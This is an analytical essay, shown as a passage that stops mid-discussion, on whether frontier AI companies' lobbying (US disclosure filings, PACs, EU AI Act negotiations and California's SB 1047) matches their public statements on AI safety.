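# Demanding that AI companies' lobbying match their stated safety positions

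## What the demand asks for, and how companies influence policy

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Frontier developers also try to shape the laws that would bind them, and some have worked against bills that closely resembled what they had called for. Critics want each company's lobbying to match its stated safety position, which includes what the company and its leaders have said publicly about AI risk, the rules they have called for, and the company's voluntary commitments. Lobbying alignment is the degree to which the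 two match, and is unrelated to the alignment of AI systems.

In *The White House AI Action Plan*, a talk from mid-2025, Mark Brakel complained that AI companies' lobbying didn't match their public warnings about risk. Brakel is policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The White House had asked for comments on its coming AI plan and received more than 8,000. Brakel said OpenAI had pushed loudly in Washington for a tax credit for training data center ventilation engineers, while companies talk on podcasts about massive risks. Many corporate comments also warned of a "fragmented regulatory environment", which Brakel took as code for stopping states from passing their own AI laws. He suggested that "it would be good to bring those two narratives a little closer together."

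Of these two examples, the request for preemption is more damaging. A tax credit for engineers contradicts nothing OpenAI has said about risk; at worst, the company spent its time in Washington on something minor. Preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject, can remove an existing safety rule, though a company may sincerely prefer one national rule to fifty. So the complaint contains more than one demand, and a company could satisfy one and fail another.

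### Three versions of the demand

The weakest version of the demand requires only disclosure. A company meets it by publishing what it lobbied on, which side it took, what changes it asked for, and which trade associations and political groups it pays. It could oppose every AI bill in the country and still comply, as long as it disclosed everything, including any private letters to a governor's office or payments to groups that run advertisements against a bill.

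Non-opposition goes further and requires a company not to oppose rules of the kind it publicly endorses. The company may stay silent on those rules, and it may still fight unrelated ones, such as a copyright bill. A developer clearly violates this demand if it calls for outside testing of dangerous models and then asks a governor to veto a bill requiring that testing. Most real disputes are less clear, because people can disagree about whether a bill is of the kind the company endorsed. A company may like a bill's testing clause but object to its liability clause, or it may want the same rule from Congress rather than a state. One reasonable check is whether the company has said what text it would accept. It has a fair defense if it names an amendment and drops its opposition once it gets that amendment, but not if it finds a new objection each time.

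Under the most demanding version, a company must endorse such bills, testify for them and have its lobbyists work to pass them, so silence counts as a failure. Nobody could sensibly apply this standard to every bill. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an investigation by the news division of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress. Some critics would also prefer companies to have a smaller role in writing their own rules. The demand is easiest to defend when a company has publicly called for a specific measure and a bill then proposes it.

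Suppose a developer has called for mandatory reporting of AI incidents, says nothing about a bill that would require it, and belongs to a trade association that writes to legislators against the bill. If the developer publishes its membership and the association's letter, it has met the demand for disclosure but not the demand for support. It has failed to meet the demand for non-opposition only if the letter counts as its own act. The developer paid for the letter and could have dissented in public, but an association with dozens of members cannot speak for each of them on everything. In practice disclosure has to come first, because outsiders cannot check the other two demands without knowing which side a company took.

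The people who make these demands have different aims. Brakel's institute is a campaign group that also publishes the AI Safety Index, which grades the companies. Former OpenAI employees made the demand in 2024, when the company opposed a California safety bill, and current staff have since made it too, as have legislators whose bills the industry opposed. Eileen O'Grady of Public Citizen makes a different criticism of AI lobbying. She says that corporate lobbyists should not dictate how Congress regulates AI, as Moore reports in *AI Boom on K Street* (2026). Because she objects to corporate influence itself, a company could not answer her by lobbying for stricter rules.

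### Letters, testimony and hired lobbyists

Direct lobbying is influence that a company exerts in its own name. The clearest form is a letter or testimony, because it normally states a position. Testimony at an open hearing is public, and so are comments to an agency that posts them, which is how Brakel could search the White House submissions. But no general US rule requires a company to publish a letter to a legislator, so these letters become public when the sender, the recipient or a journalist releases them. California's legislative committees list a bill's supporters and opponents in their analyses, but this does not always settle whether a company opposed a bill. Tech Oversight Project's *Big Tech Buying Influence, Threatening Nonprofits, and … Summoning the Antichrist?*, a campaign group's newsletter, disputes OpenAI's statement that it never officially registered opposition to a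 California bill.

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers federal lobbyists. A company with its own lobbyists registers with Congress and files a quarterly report on Form LD-2. An outside lobbying firm must register separately for each client, as Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid did for Anthropic, and files its own reports. The Act defines a lobbyist, roughly, as someone who is paid to lobby, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying. A chief executive who meets a few senators a year usually does not meet this definition.

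Anthropic (2026) reported $1,560,000 in lobbying expenses for the first quarter of 2026 and listed seven lobbyists. It disclosed earlier government jobs for the three new lobbyists, one of whom had been deputy chief of staff to a House member until that January. It contacted the House, the Senate and the White House Office. The topics range from export controls to health care and Pentagon procurement, and the report lists several bills by number, including the KIDS Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. One entry reads only "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards". Nearly the same topics appear under each of the codes for computers, science and defense, so a reader cannot divide the $1.56 million among them. The report does not give Anthropic's position on any bill, and the Act does not require it to.

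Other reports give less detail. In OpenAI's report for the last quarter of 2025, an *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026), the entry under the issue code for computers reads "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". OpenAI spent $890,000 on lobbying that quarter, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). Earlier OpenAI filings did name bills. ProPublica's database page *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists four, including Senator John Thune's Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act. The record doesn't show whether OpenAI wanted that bill passed, amended or defeated.

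Collecting the reports in bulk does not help much. cainhillier tried this in *Feeling the Elephant*, a blog post from the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, and found that a report can group several issues together. In one 2024 report, a firm that Microsoft had paid $60,000 grouped AI with cloud computing, supply chains, privacy and government surveillance. A reader cannot tell which of these the lobbyists pushed hardest, or whose offices they visited. Keyword searches also return irrelevant results. A search for "safety" finds child protection as well as misaligned AI, and nearly all the results for "preemption" concerned banks and other financial institutions.

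Two companies' totals are not always comparable, because the form lets a filer count expenses by the Act's own definitions, as Anthropic did, or by one of two tax-code definitions, which include some state lobbying and some campaigns aimed at the public. The Act covers only lobbying of the federal government, and states keep their own registers. Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025).

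### Trade associations

Companies lobby indirectly through groups they fund or belong to, usually trade associations. These are membership bodies that represent an industry, such as TechNet or the Computer and Communications Industry Association. An association that employs lobbyists files the same quarterly report as a company and likewise need not disclose which side it took on an issue. It must name a member only if that member gives more than $5,000 in a quarter toward the lobbying and actively helps plan or direct it. The member's own report need not mention the association's position or itemize the dues the member pays.

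Tanglis and O'Grady note that OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Data Center Coalition, along with many larger technology companies. The coalition's federal lobbying spending rose from $123,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $420,000 a year later, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The filings would not show which members asked for what, which makes it hard to trace a position back to a company.

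Some of companies' efforts to influence policy do not appear in lobbying records. Tanglis and O'Grady describe data center companies and their representatives taking part in the stakeholder process of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates wholesale electricity. Lobbying records also omit advertising. Tech Oversight Project counted more than 90 ads in California in which the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, attacked a 2025 bill as an "education ban".

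### Election money

Federal law bars a company from giving its own money to a candidate for Congress or the presidency, but the company may set up an ordinary political action committee (PAC), which collects voluntary donations from employees and gives them to candidates. Anthropic set one up in April 2026, and the law caps each employee's donations to it at $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). The PAC reports to the Federal Election Commission, which publishes the names of the recipients and larger donors.

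A super PAC may raise unlimited sums from companies and individuals and spend them on elections, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It must also report its donors to the Commission. These reports do not show what policy the spending is meant to advance. Leading the Future, a super PAC whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has opposed Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-sponsored an AI safety bill, but Moore found that most of the group's early ads did not mention AI.

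A 501(c)(4) group is a nonprofit that may campaign on policy and, within limits, on elections. The public copy of its yearly tax return normally leaves out donors' names. If a company gives to such a group and the group gives to a super PAC, the super PAC will name the nonprofit as its donor, not the company. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes Leading the Future as a network that includes both a 501(c)(4) and a super PAC. A company can still disclose its gift, as Anthropic did with its $20 million for Public First, a rival advocacy group that backs candidates who favor AI safety rules. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that gift in February.

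State rules can be stricter about disclosing who backs a committee. On a California form from January 2026, OpenAI (2026) identified a committee whose registered name includes "sponsored by OpenAI". An OpenAI representative signed the form under penalty of perjury.

Executives also give their own money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a super PAC that favors AI safeguards, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026). The Federal Election Commission publishes the donor's name and employer, but it is hard to decide whether such a gift should count as the company's. A company can hardly forbid its leaders to take part in politics, but a large gift from one of them may affect a bill's sponsor more than anything its lobbyists do.

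### How much AI lobbying there is

Tanglis and O'Grady searched House lobbying records from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centers. They found 1,332 lobbyists working on these issues in 2022, 11% of all registered federal lobbyists, and 3,570 in 2025, or 26%. The number of lobbyist-client pairs, which counts a lobbyist once for each client, rose faster, from 1,672 to 6,110. Corporations or their trade groups accounted for 82% of the 2025 pairs. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

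The count includes a hospital's lobbyist who raised AI once among ten other topics, but omits someone who wrote "energy infrastructure" and meant data centers. It is also not enough to support the report's larger claim that the surge has "effectively throttled" federal regulation, because Congress has stalled on many subjects and the count doesn't show what the lobbyists asked for.

Frontier developers are a small but fast-growing part of this lobbying. Axios reported that Anthropic's federal spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's rose from $560,000 to $1 million. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026), a review by the political reform group Issue One. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying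 spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) noted that Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, on subjects that included AI safety standards. Meta still spends far more than either company, with $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

POGO put combined lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million for that third quarter, 23% more than in the second. That implies roughly $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million. The gap probably comes from reports filed by outside lobbying firms, which can overlap with a company's own total, so the two series should not be combined.

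Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the imbalance when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", given Anthropic's $20 million and Amodei's own gift. The quarterly lobbying totals can't be used to measure how much he overstated it, because they combine a company's spending for and against rules.

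## The EU AI Act: public calls for regulation and private requests to soften it

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by use, banning a few uses, such as social scoring, and classing others as high-risk, including hiring, education and law enforcement. Before selling a high-risk system, a company would have to put it through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's rules on matters such as data, transparency and human oversight. The draft left out general-purpose systems, which have no single use. National governments negotiate EU laws in the Council, and in 2022 France, then its chair, proposed duties for the developers of these systems too. Most of the lobbying described below concerned that proposal.

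### What the companies asked for in 2022

Google objected early and partly in public. At a conference that Google sponsored in April 2022, its vice president Marian Croak argued that responsibility for complying should fall on the companies that adapt a general model to a risky task. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, found the same argument in a paper that Google sent the Commission that July. Microsoft also made this argument in an open letter, writing that it saw "no need" for a section on general-purpose AI.

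BSA, a software trade association that Microsoft created in 1988, joined the lobbying in September by circulating a letter that urged the EU to reject the proposals. The head of the European Digital SME Alliance told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of its small member firms to sign the letter, and that the alliance had advised them not to. He reasoned that if a model's developer had no duties, the duties would fall on the small firms that build on the model.

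OpenAI staff first met Commission officials in June 2022. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, OpenAI was worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reports a Commission source's complaint that OpenAI did not say what good regulation would look like. OpenAI did so in September 2022, in a seven-page White Paper with proposed legal text.

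The White Paper focused mainly on an exemption in the French draft. A developer could avoid the new duties by telling customers not to use its system for high-risk purposes, unless the developer had "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse. OpenAI reasonably objected that this would reward developers for not looking for misuse. It proposed instead to exempt a developer that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed how people might misuse the system, and took reasonable steps in response. OpenAI said it already did all of this, so its amendment would have left its own systems exempt.

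OpenAI made three smaller requests. The first was to delete a clause in a European Parliament draft report that made a system high-risk if its text could pass as human-written, and to rely on the Act's labeling rules instead. The second was to allow safety updates without a new conformity assessment. The third was to narrow the entries for hiring and education so that drafting a job description or an exam question would not count as high-risk.

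### Altman's public statements in 2023

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that regulation of AI was "essential". In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) said it was vital for companies to test models internally and externally before releasing them. He suggested that the government consider licensing or registration for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold.

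Eight days later, in London, Altman said OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* that Altman objected mainly to the high-risk label and called the law "not inherently flawed". Altman soon withdrew the threat.

These statements are easier to reconcile with the White Paper than the headlines suggested. The paper came eight months before the testimony and is about GPT-3, which Altman could reasonably have placed below his threshold. A spokesperson told Perrigo that European policymakers had asked for the paper, and that OpenAI supported the separate category Parliament later created for "foundation models", powerful models trained on large amounts of data. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now read the White Paper as a request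 to "trust us to self-regulate". That is a little unfair, since OpenAI's amendment would have made misuse assessments a legal condition of the exemption. But nobody outside the company would have checked those assessments, and Altman later told the Senate that outside testing was vital.

### The final negotiations

Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. It required developers of foundation models to assess risks and, for generative models, to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training, but it did not class general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated the final law in private.

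Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes detailed amendments that Google, Microsoft and Meta sent to national governments. Google wanted duties to apply only to the most capable foundation models, and only when they were deployed for high-risk uses. Microsoft asked negotiators to "remove references to independent experts" and to exempt models not yet on the market. Meta sent a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of articles. All three opposed the copyright disclosure requirement.

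By October the negotiators were discussing a top tier for very capable models, which outside auditors would vet regularly. Microsoft now argued that the Act should cover only such models. Google wanted the tier rejected, and compared it to regulating how a factory builds a car instead of crash-testing the car. That comparison is a weak argument for Google's position, because outside vetting is the part of the proposal closest to a crash test.

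The Future of Life Institute, in its company-by-company summary, records no position on the Act for Anthropic or xAI.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments

The most serious threat to the model rules came from European governments. Mistral AI, a French startup founded in May 2023, raised €105 million within four weeks. Cédric O, its co-founding adviser and France's former digital minister, wrote that the Act's provisions on foundation models would in effect prohibit European language models. According to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, he also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act "would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty".

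Germany had its own AI company, Aleph Alpha, which had recently raised $500 million. A person familiar with the talks told Corporate Europe Observatory that Germany increasingly supported the French position. In November, France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. The EU institutions reached a deal in December that kept binding rules for these models.

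It is hard to tell how much the two startups contributed to this. O's double role ties Mistral closely to the French debate, but the evidence about Aleph Alpha is weaker, and both governments wanted a domestic AI industry anyway. The episode also does not show the mismatch that critics complain of at OpenAI. O opposed the rules openly, so Mistral was not asking in private for the opposite of what its adviser said in public.

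### Which requests reached the law

Perrigo's June 2023 article compares the White Paper with Parliament's negotiating position, which the article calls the "final text". The Act adopted in 2024 differs from that position.

| OpenAI's request in 2022 | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Exempt general-purpose systems from the high-risk duties if the developer excludes high-risk uses and manages misuse | No high-risk label by default, but separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. The most capable models also need testing, risk mitigation and incident reporting |
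| Delete the clause on text that could pass as human | No such clause. Labeling duties remain |
| Allow safety updates without a new assessment | No general exception for safety updates |
| Narrow the hiring and education entries | OpenAI's wording does not appear, but a broader exemption covers much of the same ground |

The exemption in the last row is Article 6(3). In the text that the data protection firm DATUREX GmbH has put online, a system on the high-risk list is not treated as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. A system that only performs a preparatory task can qualify. OpenAI had asked for a focus on uses with a "material impact" on a person's opportunities, and Leufer said an earlier version of the exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". But many other companies, including European ones, lobbied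 for such an exemption, so it is unclear how much influence OpenAI had. Parliament's lawyers had criticized a draft of the exemption for letting producers decide whether the high-risk rules applied to them.

The larger companies had mixed results. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them but does not generally require outside testers, which is close to what Microsoft wanted. Developers must still publish a summary of their training data, a requirement that Google, Microsoft and Meta had resisted.

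### Should duties fall on uses or on models?

The companies answer the charge of hypocrisy by saying that they favored regulating risky uses. A firm that builds a hiring tool knows whom it will affect and can check it for bias, while the developer of the underlying model may not know the tool exists. The US government made this case to the EU in 2022, arguing that suppliers of general-purpose AI "may have limited visibility on the subsequent use" of their systems (quoted in Open Future, *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers*, 2022).

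This argument is serious for hiring tools but weaker for a company that sells access to a model over the internet. OpenAI told the EU that its interface let it review signups, apply technical oversight and stop repeated abuse, so it could see a good deal of how its models were used. A developer that lets anyone download its model, as Meta did, sees much less.

The argument also fails for dangers that come from a model's abilities, such as help with building weapons. A small business that rents access to a model can't retrain it and usually can't test it properly. Altman's licensing idea fits this view because it applied to developing and releasing a model, regardless of how customers used it.

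Whether a company contradicted itself depends on which claim it made. OpenAI's claim that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself does not contradict Altman's testimony, though a claim that the law should regulate only uses would. Microsoft's record is mixed. Its president, Brad Smith, proposed licenses for highly capable models in May 2023. The company later asked negotiators to drop the independent experts, but by October it accepted duties for such models. Google's position is the hardest to defend. The head of Google DeepMind signed the statement on extinction risk that May, and five months later Google asked negotiators to reject the tier written for the most capable models. However, the statement did not endorse any particular rule, so Google did not break a specific promise.

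### How the lobbying came to light

Most of the private papers became public because outsiders asked for them. EU law gives a right of access to documents that the Commission holds, and TIME used that right to get the White Paper and the records of OpenAI's meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory got the companies' 2023 amendments from the Swedish government, because the companies had sent them to the member states and Sweden has its own access law.

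Freedom of information requests are slow. TIME published the White Paper nine months after OpenAI sent it and six days after Parliament had voted. Outsiders also cannot use these requests to find out what a lobbyist told an individual member of Parliament, and any minutes they obtain from officials give only one side's summary of a conversation.

The EU Transparency Register is a public database of organizations that lobby the EU institutions. A company lists its yearly lobbying costs as a range, the staff involved, the EU laws it tries to influence, and the associations it belongs to. Listing associations makes indirect lobbying easier to trace than under the US rules. But a company does not have to state its position on any law or publish the papers it sends. A reader of OpenAI's entry could learn that it lobbied on the AI Act, but not that it wanted to delete a clause.

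Meeting records show part of this lobbying. Senior Commission officials reported 97 meetings on AI in 2023, and Corporate Europe Observatory counted 84 with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. In Parliament, Schyns found 1,012 recorded meetings on AI by mid-January 2023. Google had the most, 28, though a consumer organization came second with 18. The true number was higher, because at that time only the members leading work on a bill had to report meetings. Their assistants did not, and one assistant told Schyns that good lobbyists prefer to meet the assistants, who do the drafting. National diplomats in the Council, where the rules for AI models came closest to failing, did not have to report meetings either.

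### The 2025 Code of Practice and the 2026 changes

The Act left the details of model developers' duties to a Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies also lobbied over drafts of the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper from early 2025 in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach".

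OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the finished Code that summer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Its public position therefore matched its private one. Signing is weak evidence of how a company lobbied, since a company can sign a text after working to soften it.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would loosen parts of the Act and delay the duties for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint* (2026), published in January, welcomed the Commission's steps to "ease compliance timelines" for local companies. It also called for less fragmentation, as OpenAI has done in the US when arguing for federal over state rules. The same month, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) reviewed the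 wider Omnibus proposals article by article and argued that they repeated the large technology companies' main lobbying messages.

The EU adopted the AI package in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) instead attributes the changes to late technical standards and national authorities, which made compliance harder than expected. Both accounts can be true, and matching language alone can't show which mattered more. Not all of the changes favor companies. The package softens the duty to train staff about AI and simplifies registration, but it also bans systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent and strengthens the Commission's AI Office. Its stated reasons for delay concern high-risk systems, not the duties on general-purpose models that OpenAI and Google had fought over in 2022 and 2023. Three weeks after the package was adopted, OpenAI's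 *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) repeated the company's support for the Code and asked for rules that are "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based", which is compatible with almost any position on the Act.

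## California's SB 1047: opposing a bill that resembled the companies' own commitments

In February 2024, two months after the EU reached its deal, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. Like the EU's rules for general-purpose models, the bill put duties on developers regardless of how customers used a model. But it dealt only with catastrophes, and by the time legislators passed it that August, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all adopted written policies for preventing them. The dispute was therefore largely about whether a state should turn such policies into law.

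### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further) took on the same duties if it spent more than $10 million and used enough computing power. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

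Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test the model and guard against critical harm. The developer had to follow the protocol, publish a redacted copy, and assess the model before release. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. The bill also required developers to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours, protected employees who reported dangers, and made operators of large computing clusters verify their biggest customers' identities.

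Wiener had softened the bill on August 15. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of its sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The earlier version would have created a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, and asked developers for "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause critical harm. The amendments removed the division, gave its main tasks to an existing agency, and changed the standard to "reasonable care", which courts already use in negligence cases. They also dropped the penalty of perjury for false statements.

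A developer that broke the safety duties would now face civil penalties only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, which would be $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing power. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order a developer to stop before any harm occurred. One change made the bill stricter by requiring developers to publish their protocols and audit reports instead of sending them only to the division.

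### Had the companies already promised this?

Senator Scott Wiener said the bill asked large labs to do "what they've already committed to doing", namely test their models for catastrophic risk, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks*. After the final vote, he made the broader claim in his office's press release, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, that the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made".

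The companies had made these commitments to the White House in July 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to Anthropic (2024), 16 companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. Under such a framework, a company is supposed to test each new generation of models for catastrophic abilities and strengthen its safeguards once a model passes a risk threshold. Senator Scott Wiener's office has also said that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to safety testing and protocols.

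| Duty in SB 1047 | Had the companies committed to it? | What the bill added |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for critical harm before release | Yes | Records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests |
| Write and publish a safety protocol | Yes | A legal duty to follow it, and an unredacted copy for the Attorney General on request |
| Secure models against theft | Partly. Several developers already had such protections | A legal standard of reasonable protection |
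| Release no model that poses an unreasonable risk | Partly. The frameworks call for safeguards above thresholds that each company sets | A standard that a court would apply |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | No | The whole duty |
| Report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | No | The whole duty |
| Be able to shut a model down | No | The whole duty |
| Protect employees who report dangers | No, though OpenAI said its own policy did this | Legal protection, including for contractors' staff |
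| Check large computing customers | No | The whole duty |

Wiener's narrower claim is right. His broader claim is true of testing and protocols, but not of audits, deadlines or customer checks. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) wrote more carefully that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers "already claim to implement".

Promising to do something is also different from accepting a law that requires it. A company with a voluntary framework decides for itself what is too dangerous, and can rewrite the framework later. Under SB 1047, a court could find that the company had taken too little care. A company that kept every promise might still fear that judgment. In The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Wiener answered that nobody knows who will run these companies in five years or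 what pressure they will face to make a profit. That is a good reason to want a law even if every current executive is sincere.

### The trade associations, Google and Meta

Trade associations opposed the bill five months before OpenAI did. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce wrote to the state Senate on March 26 (CalChamber, 2024). By August, the coalition had decided that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill (CalChamber, *Floor Alert*, 2024). Like the bill's supporters, it cited the White House commitments, but it argued that a national approach was working because many members had signed them.

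The coalition then requested a veto on September 6 (CalChamber, 2024). The letter's signatories included TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta. It said the threats "in no way appear to be imminent", which is hard to reconcile with the extinction statement that the head of Google DeepMind had signed. It also said developers would be liable for any harm from a model that someone else built on theirs. This overstated the final text, which required the developer's own model to have caused or materially enabled the harm. But the worry had some basis, because a developer could still be liable after a stranger had altered its model.

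Google registered as "oppose unless amended". In a letter quoted by The Markup, it said the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Meta made a similar complaint, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

Meta registered "concerns" about the bill, although Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists it among the bill's opponents. In its letter, Meta complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and of unrealistic duties for open-source developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The second complaint matters more for Meta than for OpenAI, because Meta lets anyone download its models and cannot control what happens to the copies. The final bill partly addressed this complaint by applying the shutdown duty only to copies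 under the developer's control, but the developer still had to consider how others might make its model more dangerous.

Some people outside the AI companies also opposed the bill. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the August amendments but still found "substantial problems" with it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, cautiously supported the bill, according to Axios. About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also supported it, in a statement reported in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

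### What OpenAI and Anthropic wrote

OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote letters about the amended bill on August 21. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it supported the focus on safe development but opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that dangers such as biological weapons are national security matters, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle. He said states could instead regulate issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

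Kwon also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Wiener called this a "tired argument", since the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters. His reply addresses companies that threaten to move, but not those that might stop offering their models to Californians. Representative Zoe Lofgren had raised that possibility in a letter that OpenAI cited, which is on the House Science Committee Democrats' website. She noted that Meta had recently withheld advanced models from Europe.

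Anthropic had first set out its position on July 23, in the "support if amended" letter that also describes the Seoul promise. It wanted to remove the Frontier Model Division and let each company decide what its protocol contained. Under its proposal, the state could act before any harm occurred only if a company failed to publish or follow a protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the company was liable. Anthropic also asked for 15 days to report incidents, narrower whistleblower protections, and no customer checks by cloud providers. It promised to support the bill if legislators made all of its changes, but said it "may or may not" do so if they made only some.

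In its August 21 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, Anthropic (2024) said the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal. It wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that "we are not certain of this".

### The former employees' charge

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned from OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely. In their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* of August 22 (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024), they wrote that Sam Altman had often asked for AI regulation but opposed it once legislators had a real bill to vote on. They argued that OpenAI had already "largely agreed" to the bill's requirements, and that the main difference was that the bill would hold it accountable. They thought OpenAI's opposition raised doubts about how seriously it took those commitments.

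"Largely agreed" goes a little too far, since the bill added audits and other new duties. Altman's Senate testimony is better evidence for them. He had called outside testing vital and suggested licenses for powerful models. SB 1047 created no licensing system, so in that respect the bill was less demanding than his proposal. But he was speaking to Congress about federal rules, and someone can support federal licensing without supporting a state law.

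OpenAI had defended its position in a letter the day before, saying that it supported federal regulation and listing three bills in Congress that it had backed. By its own account, one gave congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, another widened access to AI research resources, and the third supported AI education. None would have required a developer to test a model, publish a protocol or hire an auditor. OpenAI also pointed to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Republican Party had promised in July 2024 to repeal.

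### When does opposing a bill contradict support for regulation?

The Nation (2024) described the industry as wanting regulation, "but just not this regulation". Any company can say that about any bill, and sometimes it will be right. These four questions help to tell whether it means it:

1. Did the company say which clauses it objected to, and why?
2. Did it propose changes that would satisfy it, and did those changes keep the parts it claimed to support?
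3. If no change could satisfy it, did it back another bill with similar duties?
4. Did it support the bill, or at least stop opposing it, once it got the changes?

Anthropic clearly passes the test of naming specific clauses. It went through the bill by section number and gave a reason for each major change. OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols, the Attorney General's powers and the Board of Frontier Models, which would have overseen the state's work under the bill. But it did so only to argue that such work belonged with the federal government, and it did not say what was wrong with the protocols themselves. This test is easy to pass, though, since the CalChamber coalition also named many clauses while insisting that nothing could fix the bill.

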